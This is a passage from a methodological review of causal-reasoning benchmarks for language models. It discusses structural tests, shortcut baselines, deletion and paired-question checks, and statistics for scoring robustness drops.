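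Random reversals made the rule unreliable during training, and the mixed networks did much better on every test with reversed links. But their success on fully reversed chains proves little, because Vashishtha and colleagues describe such chains as absent from training but also report that the mixed set contained about 12,000 of them.

The 15-variable chains with random reversals were longer than anything in training, but they hardly required longer reasoning, because a causal path in such a chain soon ends at a reversed link. Among pairs where one variable causes the other, the average path has about 1.6 links in a six-variable chain and 1.8 in a 15-variable one. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the length of an input from the amount of reasoning it requires. A long string of repeated letters takes almost no reasoning, while a short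 logic puzzle can take many steps. In forward chains the average path grows from 2.3 links to 5.3, but the order in which the variables are mentioned gives the answer. Neither test shows on its own that a network can apply the rule more times than it did in training.

Branching graphs are harder to pass this way. The mixed network with rotary encoding scored 86% with five variables but 71% with twelve. When names were eight to ten characters long instead of at most three, it scored 49%, while the mixed network without position encoding scored 99%. A tester would therefore prefer the network with rotary encoding after changing only the structure, but the one without position encoding after changing only the names.

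The team repeated the experiment with d-separation, the rule that determines which variables are independent. On branching graphs with twelve variables, the small networks scored between 52% and 56%. The score of a Llama model with eight billion parameters rose from 48% to 67% after fine-tuning on the same short chains.

### When a new structure changes the usual answer

Changing the causal structure, unlike renaming variables, often changes the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". In chains with random reversals, the correct answer to a question about a randomly chosen cause and effect is "yes" about 27% of the time with six variables and 12% with fifteen.

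Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) report an extreme case in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma on the transitivity task, and the model answered "yes" to everything. It therefore scored 100% on longer chains, where the correct answer was always "yes", and 2% on branching graphs, where it was almost always "no".

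They then added a penalty during training for answers that contradict the graph. Accuracy on branching graphs rose to 97.9%, which they present as evidence that the model had learned complex structures. But the model answered "yes" to only 17 of 10,000 questions, and answering "no" every time would have scored 98.0%. On a separate set with broken chains and irrelevant variables, the new model scored 69.8%, one point below the old model, which always answered "yes".

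### Crossing proof depth with vocabulary

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, December 2025) combines the two kinds of change. In each problem, the model must decide whether a statement follows from some facts and if-then rules. For example, Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly, so Batman is friendly. This proof has depth 2 because it applies two rules. The test covers depths 0 to 11, once with ordinary words and once with random characters in their place, such as "a#d}" for "kind".

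The task is deduction from rules, despite the paper's title. Causal questions often require such deduction, since a model has to chain links and check that several conditions hold together. But the problems contain no interventions, confounders or probabilities, so a perfect score would not show whether a model can choose the right comparison, which is the main difficulty in the revision-course problem.

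Three large models, tested without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, had the following percentage accuracies, first with ordinary words and then with random characters.

| Depth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 45 | 100 / 100 |
| 1 | 94 / 93 | 99 / 73 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 74 / 72 | 93 / 68 | 100 / 100 |
| 4 | 51 / 66 | 93 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| 7 | 53 / 56 | 91 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
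| 11 | 49 / 55 | 91 / 60 | 99 / 100 |
| All depths | 64 / 66 | 93 / 65 | 100 / 100 |

A test that changed only the names would miss GPT-4.1's decline with depth. Its overall score was about the same in both vocabularies, but with ordinary words it fell to chance by depth 4. The model answered without an extended reasoning phase and could write at most 128 tokens, so the result applies to nearly immediate answers.

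Claude Opus 4.1's score fell from 93% to 65% when the words lost their meaning. This seems to be the opposite weakness, but trouble with deduction would not explain why its worst score with random characters was at depth 0. Questions at depth 0 are the easiest, because the model only has to find the statement it is asked about among the facts. GPT-4.1 did this perfectly with the same kind of strings.

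The scoring may explain this. When a call to a model failed five times, Roy and colleagues recorded the answer as 0, meaning "does not follow". At depth 0 the right answer is always 1. At greater depths about half the right answers are 0, so a failed call is counted as right about half the time. If 55% of Claude's calls produced a 0 regardless of the problem, and it otherwise reasoned as well as it did with ordinary words, it would score 45% at depth 0 and about 72% at depth 1, very close to its actual scores. Claude may also have returned these zeros itself, perhaps because it failed to match the strings. Either way, the 28-point drop is weak evidence that Claude needs familiar words to make deductions. Its scores at the greatest depths are lower than this calculation predicts, so its reasoning may also have been worse there.

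### Encoders and decoders

Roy and colleagues mainly wanted to compare architectures. An encoder relates every word of the input to every other word, in both directions. A decoder, which most current language models use, works from left to right, and an encoder-decoder combines the two. The researchers expected encoders to be better at combining scattered premises. They fine-tuned four models on 40,000 problems with proofs, written in ordinary words and with depths of 0 to 7. Problems of depths 8 to 11 were therefore new to the models, as were the random characters.

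| Model | Type | All depths, ordinary words | All depths, random characters | Depths 8–11, ordinary words | Depths 8–11, random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Encoder | 71% | 61% | 57% | 52% |
| BART-Base | Encoder-decoder | 74% | 55% | 63% | 50% |
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder-decoder | 76% | 54% | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder | 73% | 53% | 58% | 48% |

With ordinary words, the pure encoder had the lowest score of the four models, both overall and on the new depths. It outscored the others only with random characters, mostly at depths 3 to 5. On the random-character set, the other three models did no better than always answering 1, which would score 54% because the answers at depth 0 are skewed toward 1.

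Failed outputs distort these figures too. Going by the published precision and recall, Flan-T5 gave no usable answer to 84 of the 300 random-character problems at depth 8. It got about 56% of the rest right, so missing answers rather than wrong deductions pushed its score below chance.

BERT's results show why it is worth varying vocabulary and reasoning depth together. At depth 1, it scored 65% with ordinary words and 68% with random characters, but at depth 6 it scored 80% with ordinary words and 54% with random characters. Someone who tested random characters only on one-step problems would have concluded that BERT didn't depend on familiar words.

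The case for encoders is weak for other reasons too. The models differ in size and earlier training, and the same training settings left BERT and Qwen3 with a much higher training error than the other two, so Qwen3 may have needed different settings. GPT-5, which is probably a decoder, also solved nearly all the problems. Roy and colleagues treat it as an exception because it took about 90 hours to run, compared with about ten minutes for BERT. Running time is a sensible concern, but GPT-5's results also mean that working from left to right doesn't prevent a model from solving these problems when it can reason at length first.

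### Combining effects along a path

A structural test can also ask for the same causal quantity in several ways and check whether the answers agree. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) does this with a story about eight people who receive candies at a party. Xinyu is happy if given at least seven candies. Each of the others is happy if given enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. The model answers questions such as whether Celine is happy, and whether she would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of how many candies Xinyu received.

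The researchers use many such answers to estimate the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which here is the probability that Yasmin would be happy if Xinyu were happy and unhappy if Xinyu were not. In this case, the PNS equals the average treatment effect because one guest's happiness never makes another unhappy.

Every path from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine, so Xinyu can make the difference to Yasmin only by making the difference to Celine. If Xinyu makes the difference to Celine with probability 0.5, and Celine makes the difference to Yasmin with probability 0.4, then Xinyu makes the difference to Yasmin with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Every path also passes through Daphne, which gives two more products that must equal 0.2. Maasch and colleagues call a model's reasoning valid if its estimates match the true values, and consistent if its different ways of calculating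 the same quantity agree. A tester can check consistency without knowing the true values.

They tested four Llama models, Phi-3-Mini, GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. For each quantity, they made 1,000 estimates per model and required 90% to fall within 10% of the true value.

- **o1** met the standard for every quantity and every product.
- **GPT-4o** reached at most 3% on any quantity when it answered directly. With worked examples of reasoning, on average more than 77% of its estimates for parts of the path were close enough, and more than 95% of the products. Asked directly about Xinyu and Yasmin, it got 0%.
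- **The Llama and Phi models** were neither valid nor consistent. They too got 0% on the direct question about Xinyu and Yasmin.

GPT-4o got the total wrong even though its answers about the parts implied the correct one. In the responses the researchers read, it sometimes left out a stated cause, drew a wrong conclusion from the right causes, or stopped partway through the graph. These look like mistakes in carrying out a procedure, since common beliefs about candy would not supply an answer.

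For the Llama and Phi models, and for GPT-4o without worked examples, average error grew steadily with the number of people between cause and effect. Even with worked examples, GPT-4o's average error was more than ten times higher with six people in between than with three. Part of this growth may come from measuring error relative to the true value. Effects shrink along a path because they are products of probabilities, so the same absolute mistake counts for more on a long path. The test also used only one story and one graph, as a demonstration of the method.

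### Other questions and larger graphs

Another structural shift keeps the causal model but changes the kind of question. CausalARC does this with abstract puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of cells into another. Researchers write each rule as a structural causal model in code, so they can compute what any intervention would have done to a given grid. *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models* (Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, January 2026) asked recent models to predict a counterfactual grid, write a program for the rule, or identify the logical functions that connect the cells.

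No model was best at all three. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly perfect on the logical functions. Grok 4 was better at predicting grids than at writing programs, while o4-mini was better at writing programs. With counterfactual examples added to the prompt, 11 of 17 models did as well or better on counterfactual questions, which is close to what chance would produce. The test had only six counterfactual, four programming and three logical tasks, with ten prompts for each, so the rankings could change with a few more puzzles.

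For models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from logic and graph problems that are not causal. Long chains by themselves are no longer much of an obstacle, even for small open models. In November, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on chains of up to 128 steps that contained no distracting or contradictory statements. Most models scored at or near 100% up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, the ordinary instruction-tuned models still scored 100%, while some reasoning models dropped, the worst to 70%.

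*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes, combined up to four elementary tasks in one problem, and described the problems either in graph terms or as everyday situations. Accuracy fell with graph size for every model and method. The everyday descriptions also made problems harder, but by less than larger graphs or combined tasks did, so a test that changed only the description would have missed the larger losses.

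*GraphNIAH* (October 2026) tests models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of its questions ask whether one node can be reached from another, which resembles asking whether one variable affects another through a chain. The stronger version of GPT-5.6 scored 75% on questions of depth 8 and 54% at depth 32. When the connected part of the graph grew from 100 to 250 nodes, scores for this model and three Gemini models fell from 69–88% to 43–67%. The graphs are embedded in very long inputs, so some of the loss may come from failing to find the relevant links, and the same models could do much better on a causal graph of 250 variables that fits on a few pages.

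## Checking that the test cannot be passed by a shortcut

Renaming variables or lengthening a chain exposes only shortcuts that depend on names or on short chains, and a model may use others the tester didn't anticipate. Researchers therefore also examine the test itself. They train a simple model on surface features to see how well it scores, delete information needed to answer the question, pair similar questions with opposite answers, and try the same models on a benchmark that other people built.

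Clarke and colleagues applied three of these checks to CLadder but did not use pairs. They concluded that the best language models most likely pass CLadder by exploiting patterns that its generator leaves in the questions. Their measurements are useful even if that conclusion is wrong, and some of them are evidence against it.

### A simple model as a baseline

The Clever Hans effect in psychology is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see them.

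Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, looked for similar cues in 19 benchmarks. For the most part they counted the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each question and trained a logistic regression, which predicts the answer by adding up a weight for each word or pair. Such a model can't reason about causes, so if it does well, a high score on the benchmark doesn't require causal reasoning. They measured success with Cohen's kappa:

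κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of correct answers and Pₑ is the share expected from guessing. On a yes/no test where both answers are equally common, κ = 0.2 means 60% accuracy and κ = 0.6 means 80%. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2, and at least two exceeded 0.6. Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was among the least predictable.

Clarke and colleagues then gave a simple model better features. They used a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the question, the number of probabilities it states, and whether it contains any of 27 words and phrases such as "increase" or "instead of". They also included the first, second and last probabilities, which of these are larger, and some of their products. None of the inputs records the causal graph or the names of the variables. The team trained the forest on nine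 tenths of their 9,866 new CLadder questions, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every question had been tested. The table compares the forest's accuracy with that of GPT-5.5, in per cent.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
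| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Probability of an outcome | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Choice of adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

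If yes and no are about equally common, 86.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. The earlier regression missed this because weights for "62%" and "48%" can't express that one number is larger than the other, while the forest was given that comparison as an input. A weak baseline therefore rules out only the shortcuts that its features can represent. Some of the forest's features are also more than superficial, since the product of two stated probabilities can be a term in the correct formula for the probability of an outcome.

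Clarke and colleagues traced several patterns to the generator's code. In the easy version of CLadder, the effects in each familiar story always have the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard version reverses the directions. Questions about collider bias can be answered from their wording, because the generator never produces them for a graph where X does affect Y. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y, and "yes" if it asks whether X does not affect Y. A model that recognises the graph will also reach these answers by sound reasoning, since neither cause of a collider affects the other.

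The forest shows that labelled examples are enough to score 87% on CLadder without causal reasoning. Scores on individual question types suggest that GPT-5.5 mostly doesn't rely on a similar shortcut. The collider pattern is about the easiest to pick up, yet GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on those questions even with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. It also scored 94.2% on the public easy version and 94.5% on the hard one, whereas a model that had memorized each story's usual answer would do well on one and badly on the other.

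Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points. Exposure to CLadder during training can't easily explain that gain, because the model's training data was presumably the same with reasoning on or off. A rule of thumb like "compare the first two numbers" hardly requires writing anything down, although the model may need to do so before it can apply a rule it has learned.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested more directly whether language models use the same cues as a simple model. They split the test questions by whether their classifier had answered them correctly, and compared the scores of 44 language models on the two groups. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifier got right. The researchers call this inconclusive, partly because those questions might be easier. Splitting CLadder the same way with the random forest would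 leave about 1,300 questions that the forest gets wrong, and a language model's accuracy on those would be more informative than its overall score.

### Deleting what the answer needs

A deletion test removes information needed to answer a question and checks whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. e-CARE hid the premise and found that models scored close to chance, which suggests that they could not answer its questions from the answer choices alone.

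CLadder questions begin with background conditions and a causal graph, which describes in words which variables affect which. Clarke and colleagues removed the background, then the graph, then both, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. They also removed the first stated probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher. In their view, models that reasoned formally could not have scored above 50% without those probabilities.

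That inference is premature because a sound reasoner could still answer many of the damaged questions. About a quarter of the 9,866 questions ask for the probability of an outcome or for a correlation. These are questions of association, and a reasoner should be able to answer them from the stated numbers without a graph.

Many of the others need the graph only if there is a confounder. If motivation did not influence who takes the revision course, and the course did not influence motivation, the raw and causal comparisons would agree, and comparing P(Y=1 | X=1) with P(Y=1 | X=0) would be the correct method. This comparison is a shortcut only when the model uses it without checking for confounders, although Clarke and colleagues treat it as one throughout.

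Familiar names can also let a model guess a deleted graph. For example, anyone who reads about smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer can guess which causes which. The team generated their questions only from CLadder's ordinary stories, which use such names. Repeating the deletion with nonsense words, or with placeholders like Caliper's, would prevent these guesses.

A sensible guesser should score above 50% even when a question is missing a probability. Suppose a question asks whether X raises the chance of Y and gives P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9, but omits P(Y=1 | X=0). If the missing number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, "yes" is right nine times in ten. For a visible probability p, the best guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). This averages 75% when p is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a guesser who knows nothing about CLadder would score 25 points above chance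 on such questions. Even when all the probabilities are removed, a guesser can still use the familiar stories to choose an answer.

Clarke and colleagues don't say whether the five models could reason before answering, which makes the small losses harder to interpret. A model that has to answer immediately may not use the graph, even if it would when working through the problem.

Their most convincing evidence that answers depend on wording comes from deleting one token at a time. They ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each original question and 100 times on each version with a token deleted. On one question about the probability of an outcome, the model was always right, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut its accuracy to about zero. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised this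 to almost 100%.

A procedure that computed the answer from the probabilities would not behave like this. But GPT-5.2 was apparently run without reasoning in these tests, and without reasoning it scored 74.9% on this question type, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. The result is good evidence that its answers without reasoning depend on incidental words, but it doesn't show whether its answers with reasoning do too.

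### Pairing similar questions with opposite answers

A deletion test works better when the deleted sentence determines the answer. The original revision-course numbers make such a test possible, because the course looks helpful overall but is associated with a lower pass rate within each group.

| Stated graph | Pass rate if all take the course | If none do | Does the course help overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
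| Motivation affects who takes the course | 45% | 55% | No |
| The course affects motivation | 60% | 40% | Yes |

The two versions have the same numbers and differ only in the direction of one arrow. In both, motivation and the course affect the result. In the second, motivation is a mediator, so the increase in motivation is part of the course's effect and the raw comparison is correct. Any rule that ignores the graph gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one right. Without the sentence about the arrow, the two questions would be identical and no method could do better than 50% on the pair.

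In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) built a whole benchmark from a different kind of pair. Each pair consists of two questions about the same three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. One question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the other asks whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both. The monsoon is a confounder, so the answers are "no" and "yes".

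In half of the pairs, one event directly causes the other, so that the type of question doesn't give away the answer. For example, typing practice improves typing speed, and the city's budget week affects neither. The answer to the direct question is then "yes", and the answer to the question about a common cause is "no". Separate sets cover chains and colliders in the same way. Half of the pairs are phrased as questions and half as statements that the model must judge. The team also replaced events that appeared too often in one category.

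One question from each pair goes into the training set, and its partner, which has the same events but the opposite answer, goes into the test set. Because of this unusual split, a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in three ways. One version learned from answers alone. Another learned from a written causal explanation followed by the answer. For the third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the explanation, starting with its first words, so that it would learn to do without them. They also repeated the last two methods with the same irrelevant passage in front of every explanation. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions per set, in per cent, was:

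| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Explanations | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Implicit | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Explanations, irrelevant prefix | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Implicit, irrelevant prefix | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

Answer-only training seems to have taught both models very little. The first model's accuracy stayed within three points of its untrained level, and that of the second, IBM's PowerMoE-3B, changed by about a point or less. Wang and colleagues think the poor results show that the first model matched similar questions instead of analysing the causal structure, but consistent matching would have pushed its accuracy toward zero. One possible reason the models learned so little is that the answer depends on the combination of causal structure and question type, and neither predicts it alone.

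The split that is meant to mislead a model can also help it, because partners always have opposite answers. A model could score 100% by reversing the answer it had learned for the same three events. The explanations make this easier. All the confounder pairs with the monsoon-type structure share one explanation, which states that no directed path leads from X to Y and that adjusting for Z closes the "backdoor" between them. A model that has learned this sentence for umbrella sales and traffic jams has already learned the structure behind the test question. The rise from 52% to 89% may therefore come partly from memory. Keeping both questions of a pair out of the training set would remove both the misleading and the helpful information, and comparing the two splits would show how much each matters.

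CausalFlip also doesn't state the causal graph in its questions, so answering them requires knowing, for example, that umbrellas don't cause traffic jams. In the typing example, it may be enough to notice that the budget week doesn't belong with the other two events. The trap exists only for a model trained on the other halves of the pairs. For any other model, CausalFlip is an ordinary commonsense test. It mainly measures how well a training method handles a misleading training set, which is useful but different from measuring causal reasoning.

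The irrelevant prefix lowered scores by an average of 16 points for explanation training and 9 for implicit training. Since the prefix was in the training data, the comparison is between separately trained models and doesn't show how one model reacts to a distraction. It also favors the implicit method, which removes the earliest words from the training objective first and so removes the prefix before anything else.

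### Trying a benchmark from another team

If a model has learned causal reasoning, it should also do well on similar questions from a different generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of counterfactual yes/no questions that use invented words. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

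Clarke and colleagues conclude that high performance on CLadder doesn't generalise. Their prompt asked for a one-word answer, which matters a great deal for the models without reasoning. GPT-4o scored 52.2% in this condition, close to the 52.8% Chen and colleagues measured with a standard prompt. It scored 75.8% when Chen and colleagues had it work through the steps of CausalCoT, and 89.4% with CoIn, their own step-by-step method. GPT-4o could therefore answer most of these questions if it worked through them step by step first.

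With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%. These results are much stranger, because GPT-5.5 had answered 94.0% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly and the older GPT-4o had reached 89.4% on CounterBench itself. Human experts score 97.75%, so the questions can be answered. Something may have gone wrong in the test. The instruction to answer in one word might have cut the reasoning short, or the models might have given nearly every question the same answer, as Chen and colleagues saw some models do. The share of "yes" answers would help to distinguish these explanations. The two teams also seem to have used different versions of CounterBench, since Chen and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions and the audit used 1,200.

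Some questions can also be read in two ways. Dai and colleagues criticise one in which Blaf causes Ziklo, "Ziklo or Blaf" causes Trune, and Trune starts a chain of further events. Trune has occurred, and the model must say whether the later events would still happen without Ziklo. If Ziklo can only come from Blaf, then Blaf must have occurred and would have caused Trune anyway, so the later events would still happen, which matches the official answer, "yes". If Ziklo can also occur by itself, the answer cannot be determined.

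The forest's success on CounterBench is a further problem for the audit. The most similar questions in CLadder are the deterministic counterfactuals, and the forest did no better than guessing on those, so it's unclear what pattern it could have learned there that works on CounterBench. Questions like the one about Ziklo contain no numbers, so the forest has little to use except length and words such as "not", "or" and "instead of". If those predict the answer 79% of the time, CounterBench has surface patterns of its own and isn't a reliable check on another test. Its style isn't fully independent of CLadder's either, because the example prompts in both open with the same sentence.

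Clarke and colleagues also tested four open models before and after fine-tuning them on 4,000 CLadder questions. Their CounterBench scores rose from 50–51% to 59–72%. So models known to have trained on CLadder transferred some of what they learned to CounterBench, while the commercial models did not. This is hard to explain if the commercial models owe their CLadder scores to the same kind of exposure, and Clarke and colleagues accept that the commercial models don't seem to rely on the features that the forest and the fine-tuned models used.

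### Why new questions keep the old patterns

Even so, recent models have plausibly seen CLadder. Its code and 41,748 sample questions are public, more than 20 other evaluations have used its data, and many repositories hold copies. CausalARC reports that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being prompted to.

Generating new questions prevents a model from remembering their answers, but it doesn't change the distribution they come from. If the generator puts the two decisive probabilities first in the public questions, it does so in the new ones too. New CLadder questions are therefore an in-distribution test for a model trained on the public ones. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with the same four open models, which scored between 52% and 64% before training. After fine-tuning on 2,000 public questions, with only the answers to learn from, all four exceeded 80% on newly generated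 questions, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. The team interprets this as a sign that the models learned simple patterns, since a larger model would probably learn harder skills faster.

They propose three remedies. The first is to build a generator so realistic that every pattern in its output also holds in the real world, which they consider unlikely unless the data come from real systems. The second is to keep the generator and all its output secret, as organisers of a competition between statistical methods have done with some success. The third is to always report the score of a simple model trained on the public data.

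Keeping a test secret is the best protection against exposure, but it prevents outsiders from finding faults. Clarke and colleagues found the constant answers to collider questions by reading public code. Dai and colleagues found the eight faulty CLadder questions (two with missing information, five ambiguous, one with a wrong answer) because they could sample the test's questions. An outside auditor with access to the code would solve part of this problem. A secret test also loses some of its protection with use, since testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

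A simple baseline is easy to run on a public test, but it can miss patterns, as the word-pair classifier did with CLadder. It also doesn't show which method a language model used. It is mainly useful for judging which scores are notable. The forest gets 97% on CLadder's treatment-effect questions, so even a perfect score there is weak evidence of causal reasoning. On deterministic counterfactuals, any score above 50% needs an explanation other than the forest's features.

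Clarke and colleagues doubt that the generator's flaws are easy to fix, since many patterns seem to come from the generation process itself. But some flaws have obvious fixes. The generator could ask the collider question about graphs where the effect exists, shuffle the order of the probabilities, and give each story effects in both directions. It could also produce pairs like the two revision-course graphs, in which the numbers are identical and only the causal structure determines the answer. After each fix, the team could retrain the simple model to see which patterns remain.

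## Scoring the drop

Even when a test has no shortcuts left, researchers have to turn the scores on the original and altered items into a measure of how much the change hurt performance. They can do this in several ways, and their choice can make the same model look robust or fragile.

### One result, several sizes

In Caliper, the placeholder test, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 320 of 500 yes/no questions (64.0%) with the original names and 277 (55.4%) with placeholders.

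| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 64.0 − 55.4 | 8.6 points |
| Relative drop | 8.6 / 64.0 | 13% |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | 8.6 / (64.0 − 50) | 61% |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.554 − 2 arcsin √0.640 | −0.18 |

The relative drop counts lucky guesses as ability, so it would have been only 22% even if the model had fallen all the way to guessing. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the relative drop is also lopsided. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5%, while the reverse rise counts as −700%. They recommend Cohen's h, which has the same size in both directions. Qwen's loss has an h below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. But h also ignores guessing, so the same two accuracies give the same h whether a question has two options or ten.

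Correcting for chance also changes comparisons between tests. The large models in Caliper lost 29.6 points on CRASS and only 6.7 on CLadder, but guessing scores 25% on CRASS's four-option questions. As a share of above-chance accuracy, the losses are 44% on CRASS, 47% on CLadder and 58% on e-CARE. After the same correction, the five-field form that Yu and Zhou tried shows little benefit. With the form, the small models' gap shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but the share lost fell only from 56% to 53%.

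The 50% baseline is right only if "yes" and "no" are equally common. If 55% of the right answers were "yes", a model could score 55% by always saying "yes", and Qwen would have lost 96% of its margin over that strategy. The imbalance is larger in Corr2Cause, where always answering "invalid" gives 84.77% accuracy and an F1 of zero, the same scores as GPT-3 Ada. When Jin and colleagues changed the letters, the accuracy of their best fine-tuned classifier on one kind of indirect cause fell only from 98.9% to 93.6%, but its F1 more than halved. The published scores imply about 375 such items, 33 of them valid, so always answering "invalid" would have scored 91.2%. The classifier got 29 more items right than that strategy would have before the change, and 9 more after it.

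The baseline for F1 depends on the share of claims that are valid. If that share is p, always answering "valid" gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 26% on Corr2Cause but 67% on a balanced set. Each set of items therefore needs its own baseline. So does each subset, because a set can be balanced overall even if all its items at one proof depth have the same answer, as in the encoder study.

### Near chance and near perfect

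When a model already scores near chance, its score cannot fall much further unless a change, such as a premise that contradicts common belief, pushes it towards wrong answers. On Caliper's association questions, the small models averaged only 0.8 points above chance, while the standard error of one model's score is about 2.2 points. The share of above-chance accuracy lost is also unreliable here, because it divides by a number close to zero.

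One remedy is to keep only the problems that the model can solve. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) does this with mathematics problems, labeling a model's performance on a problem only if the model always solved the original version. The label is "robust" if the largest drop under any kind of rewrite is at most 10 points and "spurious" if it is at least 25.

Selecting items that a model answered correctly on a single attempt would create a false drop in accuracy. Suppose a model has a 64% chance of answering each item correctly, whatever names the item uses. The items it gets right would show 100% accuracy on the first attempt and 64% on the next, even if the wording stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this by selecting items with one set of attempts and measuring the drop with new ones.

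Near-perfect scores also limit what a test can detect. If a model's average accuracy over two versions is 95%, at most 10% of its answers can switch between right and wrong. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues gave nine models questions from six datasets in 24 variants each, including paraphrases and different sampling settings. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in how often a model gave the same answer to all 24 variants.

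Arithmetic alone doesn't explain this. On film reviews, where the models scored 95–97%, they were consistent on 81–94% of items. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have been consistent on 33–54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task. But two versions of the open model gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy on a reading test and by 22 points in consistency, so models with high scores still need to be tested on altered items. None of the six datasets tests formal causal reasoning.

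Models with different starting scores are hard to compare directly. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a method from image recognition. Researchers use many baseline models to fit a line that predicts a model's accuracy after the shift, given its accuracy before, and then score each model by its difference from that prediction. They fit the line to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 98% is much larger than one from 60% to 59%. The method needs results from many models on the same two test sets, and such results are rarely available for causal tests.

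### Counting changed answers

Two accuracy scores don't show how many individual answers changed. Paired scoring compares the model's answers to the two versions of each item. Let L be the number of items that go from right to wrong and G the number that go from wrong to right. McNemar's test asks whether the changes favour one direction:

z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

Items that stay right or stay wrong don't enter the formula. The counts below are invented, but both columns fit the Caliper result above.

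| | Fewer changes | More changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (L) | 90 | 200 |
| Wrong to right (G) | 47 | 157 |
| Net loss | 43 items, 8.6 points | 43 items, 8.6 points |
| z | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Share of answers changed | 27% | 71% |

A z of 3.7 or more in either direction would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests, and a z of 2.3 or more about twice in 100. The second model changes its answers far more often, but the evidence that its accuracy fell is weaker because most of those changes cancel out. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, only about 48% would change. A change in 71% of answers would mean that the new names tended to reverse them, which the accuracy scores would not show.

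Real tests also show large changes that cancel out. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing science questions caused a small model to miss 149 it had answered correctly and to correctly answer 102 it had missed, for a net loss of 1.9 points. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) reports a word-swapping edit that changed about fifty of each model's answers but left accuracy almost the same.

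The share of changed answers needs a baseline too, because a model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. If a model had a 64% chance of answering each item correctly, two runs on identical text would differ in correctness on about 46% of items. Running the original questions twice shows how much of the change is due to the new wording.

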